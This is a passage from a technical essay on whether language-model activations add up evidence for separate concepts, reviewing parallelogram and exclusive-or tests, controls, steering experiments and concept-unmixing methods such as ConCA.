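This test examines the shape of labelled groups, whereas unsupervised clustering looks for groups without using labels, and the researcher then tries to match them to concepts. Clustering can miss the predicted structure because common methods look for compact groups, and the formula predicts long, flat ones. K-means, for example, places a fixed number of centres so that the points are as close as possible to their nearest centre. In the earlier two-concept example, the lines for log-odds of 2 and 3 for the past are 0.71 apart. If the log-odds of plural range from −3 to 3, each line is about 8.5 units long. K-means with two centres then cuts across both lines and divides the texts into mostly singular and mostly plural rather than by tense, even though the affine structure is perfect.

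*Concept Component Analysis* includes a plot of clusters made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a page. t-SNE converts each point's distances to all the others into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that the new probabilities match the old ones as closely as possible. Points that were close together mostly stay close, but lengths, angles and the gaps between groups can change. A flat group and a curved one can look the same in the plot, and parallel lines may not stay parallel. Because the plot has only two dimensions, it also cannot show how many dimensions a group originally filled.

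The picture from Liu and colleagues shows features rather than activations. They used their method and several sparse autoencoders to extract features from the texts of one classification task, then plotted them and coloured the points by class. Their method produced more compact and better separated clusters, which they offer as a reason why classifiers work well on its features after seeing few examples. Their remark about affine subspaces is in a different appendix, without an experiment to test it.

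Their word pairs were not designed for this test either. Each of the 27 sets varies only one concept, as do the sets they later added for 23 more concepts, such as politeness and certainty. Some of the words could be used in a small crossed design. For example, "actor" and "actress" are already a pair for gender, and adding "actors" and "actresses" would cross gender with number.

### Four averages and a parallelogram

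With two binary concepts, the test reduces to a sum of four vectors. Let $m_{11}$ be the average activation for past plural texts, $m_{10}$ for past singular, $m_{01}$ for present plural and $m_{00}$ for present singular. If the evidence for each value is equally strong in every group, the mixing formula implies

$$\Delta = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00} = 0$$

This equals $(m_{11} - m_{01}) - (m_{10} - m_{00})$, the change in average activation from present to past among plural texts minus the corresponding change among singular texts. When the two changes are equal, the four averages are the corners of a parallelogram.

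For a numerical example, take activations with three entries, a tense direction of (1, 0, 0) and a plural direction of (1, 1, 0). Let the log-odds be 2 or −2 for the past and 1 or −1 for the plural:

| Case | $m_{11}$ | $m_{10}$ | $m_{01}$ | $m_{00}$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum, equal evidence | (3, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−3, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A neuron that responds only to past plurals | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−3, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
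| Exact sum, stronger evidence for the past in singular texts | (3, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−3, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |

The top row passes and the middle row fails. The bottom row also gives a nonzero vector, although its activations follow the mixing formula exactly. English verbs such as "put" could produce this case. "The dog put" must be past tense, because the present would be "puts", but "The dogs put" could be either tense. If such verbs raise the average log-odds for the past from 2 to 3 in singular texts, $m_{10}$ moves one unit along the tense direction and the group means no longer form a parallelogram.

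In general, let $\lambda^{11}$ be the average log-odds of a concept in the past plural group, and so on for the other groups. Under exact mixing,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{tense}}\, a_{\text{tense}} + s_{\text{plural}}\, a_{\text{plural}}, \qquad s = \lambda^{11} - \lambda^{10} - \lambda^{01} + \lambda^{00}$$

where $s$ is computed separately for each concept. Uneven evidence can therefore make $\Delta$ nonzero, but only within the span of the two concept directions. All four averages still lie in one plane. Four arbitrary points in a high-dimensional space usually do not, so this remains a real restriction. In the example, the plane through the other three averages passes through $m_{11}$ in the top and bottom rows and misses it by 2 in the middle row.

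The plane test can miss some interactions between concepts. For example, a network might represent tense half as strongly in plural texts even when the evidence is the same. This shortens one side of the figure but leaves every corner in the plane, as weaker evidence for tense in plural texts would. Only an independent estimate of the evidence can distinguish the two cases.

Sampling noise is another difficulty because it makes the measured length of $\Delta$ positive even when the true length is zero. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly split the texts in half, estimate the interaction in each half, and take the inner product of the two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves cancels on average, while a real interaction remains.

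Even a real interaction may be too small to matter. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled every effect on the next token. Even when the language contained no interaction between words and word classes, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer developed one. Its confidence interval excluded zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. But in the widest networks, the interaction typically made up only about 0.6 per cent of the measured representation. Because the mixing formula is an approximation, testing it requires a limit on the interaction's size, set in advance, as well as a check of whether the interaction is zero. One suitable measure is the interaction's share of the variance between group averages, which *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses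 for the effects of tasks and tokens.

### Why clusters and linear log-odds prove little

If the past-tense texts all end in "was" and the present-tense texts all end in "is", their activations will form two clusters even in an untrained network with random weights, because each word has its own vector and the network passes that vector on. Word identity can even produce a parallelogram. Suppose a network adds up the vectors of the words in each of "dogs ran", "dog ran", "dogs run" and "dog run". Replacing "run" with "ran" then makes the same change whether the noun is "dog" or "dogs", so $\Delta$ is exactly zero without any representation of tense or number.

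Linear log-odds are also easy to obtain. Suppose that the activations for each value of a concept form a Gaussian cloud, with mean $\mu_1$ for one value and $\mu_0$ for the other, and that both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, meaning the same size, shape and orientation. The logarithm of each cloud's density contains the term

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

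Subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels the part that is quadratic in $f$, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p(1 \mid f)}{p(0 \mid f)} = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f + \text{constant}$$

This holds for measurements from any source. If two equally common species of fish have average lengths of 10 and 12 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the log-odds that a fish belongs to the longer species are twice its length in centimetres minus 22. These log-odds are linear in length, even though the lengths did not come from a model trained to predict anything. A probe with accurate, linear log-odds therefore does not show that next-token prediction created a mixture of evidence.

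It also does not show that two concepts combine additively. The four averages in the failing row of the table could be the centres of four Gaussian clouds with equal covariance. The log-odds between any two of these clouds would then be exactly linear, but the past plural average would still be outside the plane through the other three.

### Controls

A researcher can measure how much of the structure comes from the words and the architecture by running the same test on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If the untrained copy passes nearly as well as the trained one, the result provides little evidence of learned concepts.

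An affine subspace fitted to sentences with "walked" and "walks" may reflect those particular verbs rather than tense in general. Testing it on sentences with "sank" and "sinks", or on sentences that mark tense with phrases such as "last year", can help distinguish the two. The sentences should also have similar lengths and contain words of similar frequency.

Shuffling the labels provides a baseline for $\Delta$, but the researcher should exchange the labels of whole groups rather than relabel individual texts. Relabelling individual texts mixes the groups so thoroughly that all four averages nearly coincide, so $\Delta$ is close to zero even if the concepts don't combine linearly. In the passing row of the table, exchanging the labels of the two past-tense groups changes $\Delta$ from zero to (−4, −4, 0). The plane test gives the same result however the corners are labelled, so its baseline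 should be randomly placed points with similar distances between them.

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with the classic evidence that word vectors form parallelograms in analogies. The point predicted by the arithmetic is often closest to one of the three input words, and the expected answer is selected only because the test excludes those words. The expected answer can also often be predicted from its similarity to the input words, without using the relation between them. A parallelogram test should therefore report how far the fourth average is from its predicted position, relative to the side lengths, as well as whether the nearest candidate is the right one.

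### Experiments that cover parts of the test

Nobody appears to have published the full test, which would cross the concepts, fit an affine subspace to the last-layer activations for each concept value, and measure distances on unseen combinations. Several experiments are similar in some respects.

*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) looks for concepts by clustering differences between activations. The method pairs texts, images or sounds at random, subtracts one activation from the other, and runs a weighted version of k-means on the differences. The centre of each cluster serves as a concept direction. The paper tests the method on 874 labelled attributes by finding the single direction that best predicts each one. The method had the lowest error of the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks, with an average rank of 1.65, against 2.65 for the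 best sparse autoencoder. But its predictions could still be poor. For the sentiment of film reviews in the language model DeBERTa, the loss was 0.685, only slightly below the 0.693 from always answering "50 per cent".

Differences between random texts usually mix several concepts, so a cluster centre need not be the column of a single concept. Cornet and colleagues also point out that treating the raw difference as the best separating direction assumes that each group scatters equally in every direction. The affine prediction, that groups are long and flat, is nearly the opposite. An extension that allowed for uneven scatter did not improve their results, but they tested how well the directions predict labels, not the shape of the groups, so this is not evidence against the affine prediction.

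*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces. Its method rotates the space until each activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. The idea is that a concept takes one value at a time, so activations projected onto that concept's subspace should concentrate around a few lines. If two subspaces share too much information, the method merges them. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered a separate subspace for each group almost perfectly.

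Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using five pieces of information whose role earlier research had traced, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from a different text and measured how unevenly the effect on the output was spread across subspaces. They scored this with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have an equal effect and approaches 1 when a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random subspaces.

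If a subspace contained only one fixed point for each value of a concept, texts sharing a value would lie in one affine subspace, as in the simpler additive model. The experiment supports the idea that information has its own location, but it doesn't test whether a value keeps the same position when other concepts change. It also requires different concepts to have perpendicular directions, which the mixing formula doesn't require, and it examines middle layers instead of the last one.

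Neuroscientists have developed measures that do cross the values of several variables. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it, and the rules switched without warning between two contexts. This gave eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each division, the researchers trained a linear decoder on some conditions and measured its accuracy on the others, which they call cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). They also computed a parallelism score, the cosine of the angle between the steps from one value to the other under different conditions.

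Shortly after a picture appeared, an ordinary probe trained on all conditions could identify the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP was at chance. Just before the picture appeared, CCGP and the parallelism score showed an abstract representation of context in all three brain areas, whereas a search for clusters alone would have detected one only in the hippocampus.

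Both measures differ from the parallelogram test. The parallelism score ignores length, so it can be 1 even when one step is twice as long as the other. It can also be high when the plane test fails. For example, the two tense steps in the failing row of the table are (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, 0), and their score is 0.89.

CCGP can be at chance even for a perfect parallelogram. In the passing row, a decoder trained to separate plural from singular by the widest margin on the two past-tense averages puts its boundary halfway between (3, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Both present-tense averages are on the singular side of this boundary, so the decoder classifies only one of them correctly. Training on the present and testing on the past also gives an accuracy of one half. The decoder fails because the tense and plural directions are not perpendicular, which the mixing formula allows.

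Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned the monkeys' task into a text game for LLaMA and Qwen models, with made-up words in place of pictures. They compared sessions in which a model adapted to a rule switch after a single error with sessions in which it did not:

| Measure of context across different words | Adapted after one error | Did not adapt |
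|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ordinary decoding | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| CCGP | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| Parallelism score | 0.495 | 0.407 |

A score of 0.495 corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees, so even in the better sessions the step between contexts was only partly the same for different words. Exact mixing with equal evidence would give a score of 1, although noise in the averages lowers the measured value. The made-up words had scores above 0.95, but the current word comes near the end of the prompt, so its vector may explain much of this. Zeng and Wang left out the last layer, the only one the derivation of the mixing formula covers.

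They also trained models to make the steps more parallel, without training them on the game. The model then adapted after one error in 43.2 per cent of sessions, up from 16.2 per cent, which suggests the geometry affects behaviour.

The closest match to the parallelogram test is the second experiment by Houghton and colleagues, on six pretrained language models. For words such as "walk", they averaged the activations separately for noun and verb uses. They then split each average into an overall mean, an effect of the word, an effect of the grammatical class, and an interaction. With two words and two classes, each interaction vector is $\Delta/4$ or its negative. They found an interaction in all six models. It grew from layer to layer and overlapped with the directions of the word and class effects. Differences in how clearly each word indicates its class would produce such an overlap even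 under exact mixing, so only the part of the interaction outside those directions is evidence against the formula.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested every combination of three variables in prompts that can only be solved by relating them. In one prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is as long as the time from May 13 to a date the model has to complete. Using all 1,728 combinations of three months, they split the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B into the separate effects of each month and the interactions between them. In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months mainly reflected the interval between them, and removing it sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, the interaction of all three months was organised by the correct answer. Keeping only this interaction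 and the overall mean made the model more accurate than leaving its activations unchanged.

The effects of the three months are therefore far from additive, but this does not contradict the mixing formula. The formula adds up evidence about hidden concepts, and the month that comes next is one of them. Its log-posterior depends jointly on all three months in the prompt, so an interaction between them can be a single term in the sum. A test that listed only the three given months as concepts would reject the formula only because it left out the next month.

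## Measuring whether evidence adds up in trained models

The mixing formula predicts amounts as well as positions. If the log-odds for the past tense double, the contribution of tense to the activation should double too. If one clue adds 1 to the log-odds and another adds 2, together they should move the activation as far as a single clue that adds 3. Bigelow and colleagues tested sums of this kind in large language models, but they measured the models' output, not their activations.

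### Examples in the prompt and added vectors

The main experiments use five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona comes with 1,000 questions that ask the model whether a statement is something it would say. "Yes" is the persona's answer to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a model cannot imitate the persona by always agreeing. The prompt contained $N$ questions with the persona's answers, where $N$ ran from 0 to 128, followed by a new question. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the probability of the persona's answer to the new question. They also steered the model by adding $m$ times a persona vector to the activations at one layer. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

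$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the log prior odds, before any examples or steering. Each unit of steering adds $a$. Earlier work had found that each further example helps less than the one before, so the examples' term should grow more slowly than $N$. It would be proportional to $N$ if the examples were independent clues of equal strength, as in the arithmetic with "refund" and "never again". If the $n$th example adds an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the total grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many examples add only twice as much.

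Bigelow and colleagues base the steering term on the assumption that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that a concept's log-odds are linear in the amount of its direction in the activation. Under this assumption, adding $m$ copies of the direction shifts the concept's log-odds by the same amount in every context.

For example, if $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona's answer reaches even odds after 16 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this number to 4, and subtracting 2 raises it to 36.

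For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues combined 29 steering strengths with 25 values of $N$ and averaged the probability over 100 random prompts per combination. They fitted the four constants to these averages, each time leaving out about three neighbouring steering strengths and predicting the results for those. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. It was about as high in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen. The correlation was 0.96 for a task in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show.

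These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they slightly overstate how well it fits. Many of the probabilities are close to 1, and any S-shaped curve that rises in roughly the right place will predict those well. Measuring the error in log-odds would be a harder test.

The additive formula breaks down under strong steering. It held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond those ranges, the probability drifted towards 0.5 regardless of how many examples the prompt contained, whereas the formula predicts that it approaches 0 or 1. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, and had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

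Bigelow and colleagues also note that the formula fits averages better than single prompts. Averaging probabilities can hide or create departures from a sum. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of −4 and half have 4, so the average probability is 0.5. If steering adds exactly 2 to the log-odds in every prompt, the average probability rises only to 0.56, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.23 rather than 2. How well the formula fits the averages therefore doesn't establish whether the two influences add in each prompt.

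### A sum in the output and a sum in the activation

The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" depend on the last activation along a single direction, $g(\text{Yes}) - g(\text{No})$. Suppose that the activation has two entries and the log-odds equal the first. Let the examples contribute $s$ and the steering $t$. The activation

$$f = (s + t,\; s\,t)$$

then gives log-odds that add perfectly, although the second entry is a pure interaction. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a perfect sum along one direction leaves all the others unconstrained. The converse is much stronger. If the whole last activation is a sum, then the log-ratio of every pair of tokens is a sum too, because each is a linear function of that activation.

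The examples and the steering vector are both evidence for the same persona. The mixing formula also requires the persona's contribution to stay the same when the tense or topic changes. These experiments did not vary a second concept, so they did not test this requirement.

A network's output can add up evidence even when an activation inside the network does not change in proportion to that evidence. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny networks on groups of three tokens. One token, the parent, is plus or minus with equal probability. Each of the other two, its children, matches the parent's sign with a fixed probability, and the three appear in random order. If the probability of a match is 0.8, one plus child gives log-odds of 1.39 that the parent is plus, and two plus children give 2.77.

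Mohammadpour and Franke examined the activation just after the layer that combines the tokens. They found that the activation was a sum of one term per token, with negligible interaction between the terms. But each term was only 0.54 to 0.57 times as large as when its token appeared alone, so the network was closer to averaging the evidence than adding it. Adding a second plus child barely moved the activation along the direction for the parent's sign.

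The output log-odds grew anyway, mostly because of the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its spread before the softmax. Besides its sign, each token has a component that identifies it as the parent or one of the children. These three components sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. This part of the activation therefore shrinks when a second token arrives, and the normalisation divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the evidence. Mohammadpour and Franke had withheld the two-child case from training for some groups. In those groups, the activation shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the others, and the log-odds fell short of the correct total.

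In these networks, then, the evidence adds up only after the final normalisation. This is consistent with the derivation of the mixing formula, which concerns the normalised activation that enters the softmax. But a researcher who measured the activation just before this normalisation would conclude that the second clue had contributed nothing.

### Evidence spread over many tokens

Each token in a text has its own activation, so evidence for a concept may be spread across many tokens. A simple way to combine it is to take the inner product of each activation with the concept's direction and add up the scores. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that this loses much of the signal. They studied texts and images, using small patches as the image tokens, with labels marking the tokens that belong to a concept such as "joy" or "person". In one collection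 of images labelled by surface material, only about 40 per cent of the tokens inside a concept scored higher than 98 per cent of the tokens outside it, even at the best layers.

The high scorers were much more reliable. The table compares three ways of deciding whether a concept is present in a sample, using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect detection.

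| Data | Last token | Average over tokens | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Argumentative essays (PERSUADE) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Texts labelled for emotion (GoEmotions) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's own tokens exceeded. Lowering the threshold added more noise than signal. But the threshold made little difference for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this is because SAE training already makes the features sparse.

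Summing log-odds over tokens is correct when the tokens are independent clues to a single fact. It can fail when the question is whether a photograph contains a person, because one patch can settle the answer. If three patches have log-odds of 5, −3 and −3 of showing a person, the sum is −1, a probability of 0.27, even though the first patch alone gives a probability above 0.99. A sum can also count the same evidence several times, because attention copies information between tokens. So even if a sum over tokens fails, contributions from different concepts may still add within one activation.

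The explanation that Goldberg and colleagues give for the high scorers bears more directly on proportionality. They analyse an attention head that looks for a concept and writes it back along the same direction. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, its new score is

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_i s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\gamma s_i s_k)}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Take 100 tokens, of which one scores 2, one scores 1 and the rest score 0, and set both constants to 1. One step turns these scores into 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.57, but the gap below them grows only to 1.13. After many steps the high-scoring tokens all attend to the same extreme token and receive nearly the same update, so their relative differences fade.

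A token's score is therefore not proportional to its original evidence, and the same difference in score can represent different amounts of evidence in different parts of the range. The long upper tail is less of a problem for the mixing formula than it seems, because a token that provides decisive evidence should have very large log-odds.

The weak results for the last token are harder to reconcile with the formula. According to the formula, the activation at the last position should contain evidence about every concept behind the text, yet that position did about as well as a randomly chosen token. One possible reason is that the last activation only has to carry information that helps predict the next token, and an emotion expressed three sentences earlier may not help.

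### Probabilities or their logarithms

An activation could also move in proportion to the probability of a concept value instead of its log-odds. The two possibilities differ most when the text nearly settles the matter:

| Probability of past tense | Distance from even odds, if linear in probability | Distance from even odds, if linear in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
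| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 |

If the activation follows the log-odds, it moves slightly farther when the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99 than when the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it follows the probability itself, it moves less than a quarter as far. Between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the relationship between the two scales is nearly linear, so an experiment confined to that range could not distinguish them.

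The best-known evidence that networks represent probabilities linearly comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from an artificial process called Mess3. The process moves among three hidden states and emits a token at each step, which gives only partial information about the state. An ideal predictor would track the probabilities of the three states, and all the sets of probabilities that can arise form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final activations to these probabilities, and it reproduced the fractal. In one test they left 80 per cent of the inputs out of the fit, and the map still worked on them. When they shuffled the pairing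 of inputs and probabilities, the fractal disappeared. A linear fit that reproduces so much detail is substantial evidence for probabilities, although none of these checks compares them with their logarithms.

The softmax helps to explain the result. With the settings that *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) gives for this experiment, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own favourite token with probability 0.85. Call two of the states A and B, and their favourite tokens "a" and "b". Bayes's rule gives the following values after a run of "a" tokens:

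| Number of "a" tokens seen | Probability of state A | Log-ratio of state A to state B | Log-ratio of next token "a" to "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 4.34 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 5.10 | 1.87 |

If the network predicts well, the activation that enters the softmax has to be linear in the last column, the log-ratio of the next tokens. Between one token and three, the log-ratio of the states more than doubles, but the log-ratio of the next tokens rises by only about a third. It levels off much as the probability does, because knowing the state for certain would still leave the next token uncertain. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where "any" is twice as common in contracts. But when the next token reveals the concept, as "was" and "is" nearly do for tense, the log-ratio of the tokens follows the log-odds of the concept. So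 either probability or log-odds can be the right scale at the last layer, depending on how sharply the next token reveals the concept.

Earlier in the network, the softmax imposes nothing directly. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked at the activation between the attention step and the nonlinear step that follows it. For moderately informative tokens, it closely matched a sum of corrections to the probability of each state $s$:

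$$p(s) + \sum_t \big[p(s \mid \text{token}_t) - p(s)\big]$$

Each token contributes separately, as in a mixture, but the contributions add up as probabilities. Suppose the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.6. After three "a" tokens, the sum gives state A a probability of 0.83, while Bayes's rule gives 0.79. With the table's sharper settings, the sum reaches 1.29 after only two tokens, which is too large to be a probability. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the nonlinear step then converts this sum into the correct probabilities. A network can therefore have an additive stage whose result is not yet correct, and the computation that corrects it need not be additive.

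Probabilities can also add across concepts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) examined how a network stores several hidden processes that run at once. They combined the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens, with nothing in the data to show that a token had parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variance, and each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. This result supports additivity, but not the idea that the network stores logarithms of the concepts' posteriors. The data favour additivity, though, because the log-probability of a token made from independent processes is exactly the sum of the log-probabilities of its five parts.

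A harder version of the experiment replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so storing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training, and those trained with more noise used more dimensions later. With 20 per cent random tokens, the networks stayed close to the solution that stores each belief separately. Gradient descent seems to find sums first, even when a sum is not the best solution.

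Evidence from large language models is less exact. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* uses the persona data of Bigelow and colleagues to study activations at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper writes each activation as a combination of three persona averages, with coefficients that sum to one. As the number of statements rose from 0 to 128, the coefficient of the correct persona went from one third to 0.95. It levelled off just below 1, as a probability would, but nobody knows the exact posterior for these prompts, so we can't use the curve to decide between the two scales.

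Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which the model learned to continue with roughly the right mean and spread. They then moved the activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. If activations were linear in log-probabilities, the output should have been a normal distribution around 500 with the same spread. If they were linear in probabilities, it should have had two peaks and an overall standard deviation of about 224. The output was much wider than linearity in log-probabilities predicts. This counts against that hypothesis but doesn't establish linearity in probabilities, because the activations for different means lay along a curve, and moving along that curve kept the output much closer to the target distribution. They also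 moved the activations before the final normalisation, where the softmax does not yet force log-ratios to be linear.

### The exclusive-or test

If concepts only add, some combinations of them should be invisible to a linear probe. The exclusive-or of two binary concepts is true when exactly one of them is true. For past tense and plural number, it picks out past singular and present plural texts. Suppose that past tense always contributes the vector $u$ and plural always contributes $v$. The four kinds of text then have the activations

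$$b, \qquad b + u, \qquad b + v, \qquad b + u + v$$

A linear probe computes a score $h(f) = w^\top f + c$ and answers "true" when it is positive. Whatever the weights,

$$h(b) + h(b + u + v) = h(b + u) + h(b + v)$$

because both sides equal $2(w^\top b + c) + w^\top u + w^\top v$. To read the exclusive-or, the probe would need negative scores for both texts on the left and positive scores for both on the right. A negative number cannot equal a positive one, so no such probe exists. This is the parallelogram test in another form.

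A probe can still classify three of the four groups correctly by separating $b$ from the rest. If the groups are the same size, an accuracy of up to 75 per cent is therefore not evidence of an interaction.

The proof also assumes equally strong evidence in every group, and the mixing formula does not. Suppose the log-odds for past and plural are as follows:

| Text | Log-odds of past | Log-odds of plural | Plural minus past | Exclusive-or |
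|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past plural | 1 | 5 | 4 | False |
| Present singular | −5 | −1 | 4 | False |
| Present plural | −1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| Past singular | 1 | −1 | −2 | True |

A threshold of 3 on the difference separates true from false perfectly, even though the activations can be an exact sum. A researcher who can read an exclusive-or from the activations therefore has to rule out uneven evidence before attributing it to an interaction.

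Some networks must represent an exclusive-or because the next token depends on it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a network on a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. Predicting the third bit with a softmax requires a direction in the last activation that separates "1" from "0", so the contributions of the two random bits cannot simply add all the way to the output. A linear map from the activations of all layers together recovered the probabilities of the process's hidden states. The distances between the recovered probability vectors matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95. A linear map from the final layer alone failed, which Shai and colleagues attribute to the network discarding distinctions that no longer affect the next token.

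Interactions also grow towards the output in networks whose task requires them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports this for a small network trained on three Markov chains, where the next token depends jointly on the chain and the current token. The interaction between chain and token made up less than 0.1 per cent of the variance between group averages in the first layer and 51 per cent in the last. In a network trained on rolls of biased dice, where the current roll does not help predict the next once the die is known, the interaction never exceeded 1.3 per cent. The networks of Mohammadpour and Franke fit the same pattern. Inferring the parent requires only a sum, even though whether two children agree is an exclusive-or, and the interaction after attention was negligible.

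Networks can also develop interactions that their task doesn't require. Houghton and colleagues found small interactions in networks whose training data contained none. These may be by-products of nonlinear layers, and a probe can magnify them. If one entry of an activation contains the exclusive-or of two concepts multiplied by 0.01, and nothing else varies there, a probe can recover it perfectly with a weight of 100, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show how small the interaction is.

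If the next token depends on the exclusive-or of two concepts, that exclusive-or can itself count as a concept, like the month that completes the date prompts. The test is therefore informative only for pairs of concepts whose exclusive-or doesn't help the model predict text.

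## Recovering separate concepts from the mixture

Even if every activation were exactly a sum of separate contributions, the activations alone would not show which direction belongs to which concept, or how much evidence each text provides for each concept. Unmixing means estimating both without labels. Liu and colleagues developed Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) to do this. Its features correlate more strongly with the outputs of concept probes than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features do. But features that are not log-posteriors could also produce such correlations, and some of the agreement may be due to chance.

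### Many mixtures fit the same activations

Take the two-concept example again, with directions (1, 0) for past tense and (1, 1) for plural. If a text has log-odds $\lambda_1$ for the past and $\lambda_2$ for the plural, there are two ways to write its activation:

$$\lambda_1 \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix} + \lambda_2 \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix} = (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2) \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix} + \lambda_2 \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

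The second version is also a mixture of two quantities, but one of them is the evidence for the past plus the evidence for the plural, which is not a concept anyone would name. Both versions rebuild every activation perfectly, so collecting more activations cannot decide between them. The same thing happens with any number of concepts. If $u$ is the vector of concept evidence and $R$ is any invertible matrix, then

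$$A u = (A R^{-1})(R u)$$

so the matrix $AR^{-1}$ and the scrambled evidence $Ru$ fit exactly as well as the true ones.

Knowing that the evidence consists of log-posteriors hardly helps to recover the separate concepts. For binary concepts with opposite columns, the activation depends only on the log-odds, which can be any real number. The sum $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ could therefore be the log-odds of some other hidden variable.

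If there are more concepts than dimensions, even knowing $A$ would not be enough to recover them, as in the example with sentiment as a third concept. ConCA estimates 32,768 features from the 2,560 entries of a Pythia-2.8B activation, so at least 30,208 of the unknowns remain free.

An extra assumption can distinguish the true directions from the scrambled version. Suppose that each text provides evidence about tense or about number, but never both. The true directions then describe every text with one nonzero quantity, whereas the scrambled version uses two for every text about number. Choosing the description with the fewest nonzero quantities therefore recovers the true directions. This is the idea behind sparse dictionary learning, the branch of statistics from which SAEs come.

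### How sparse ConCA works

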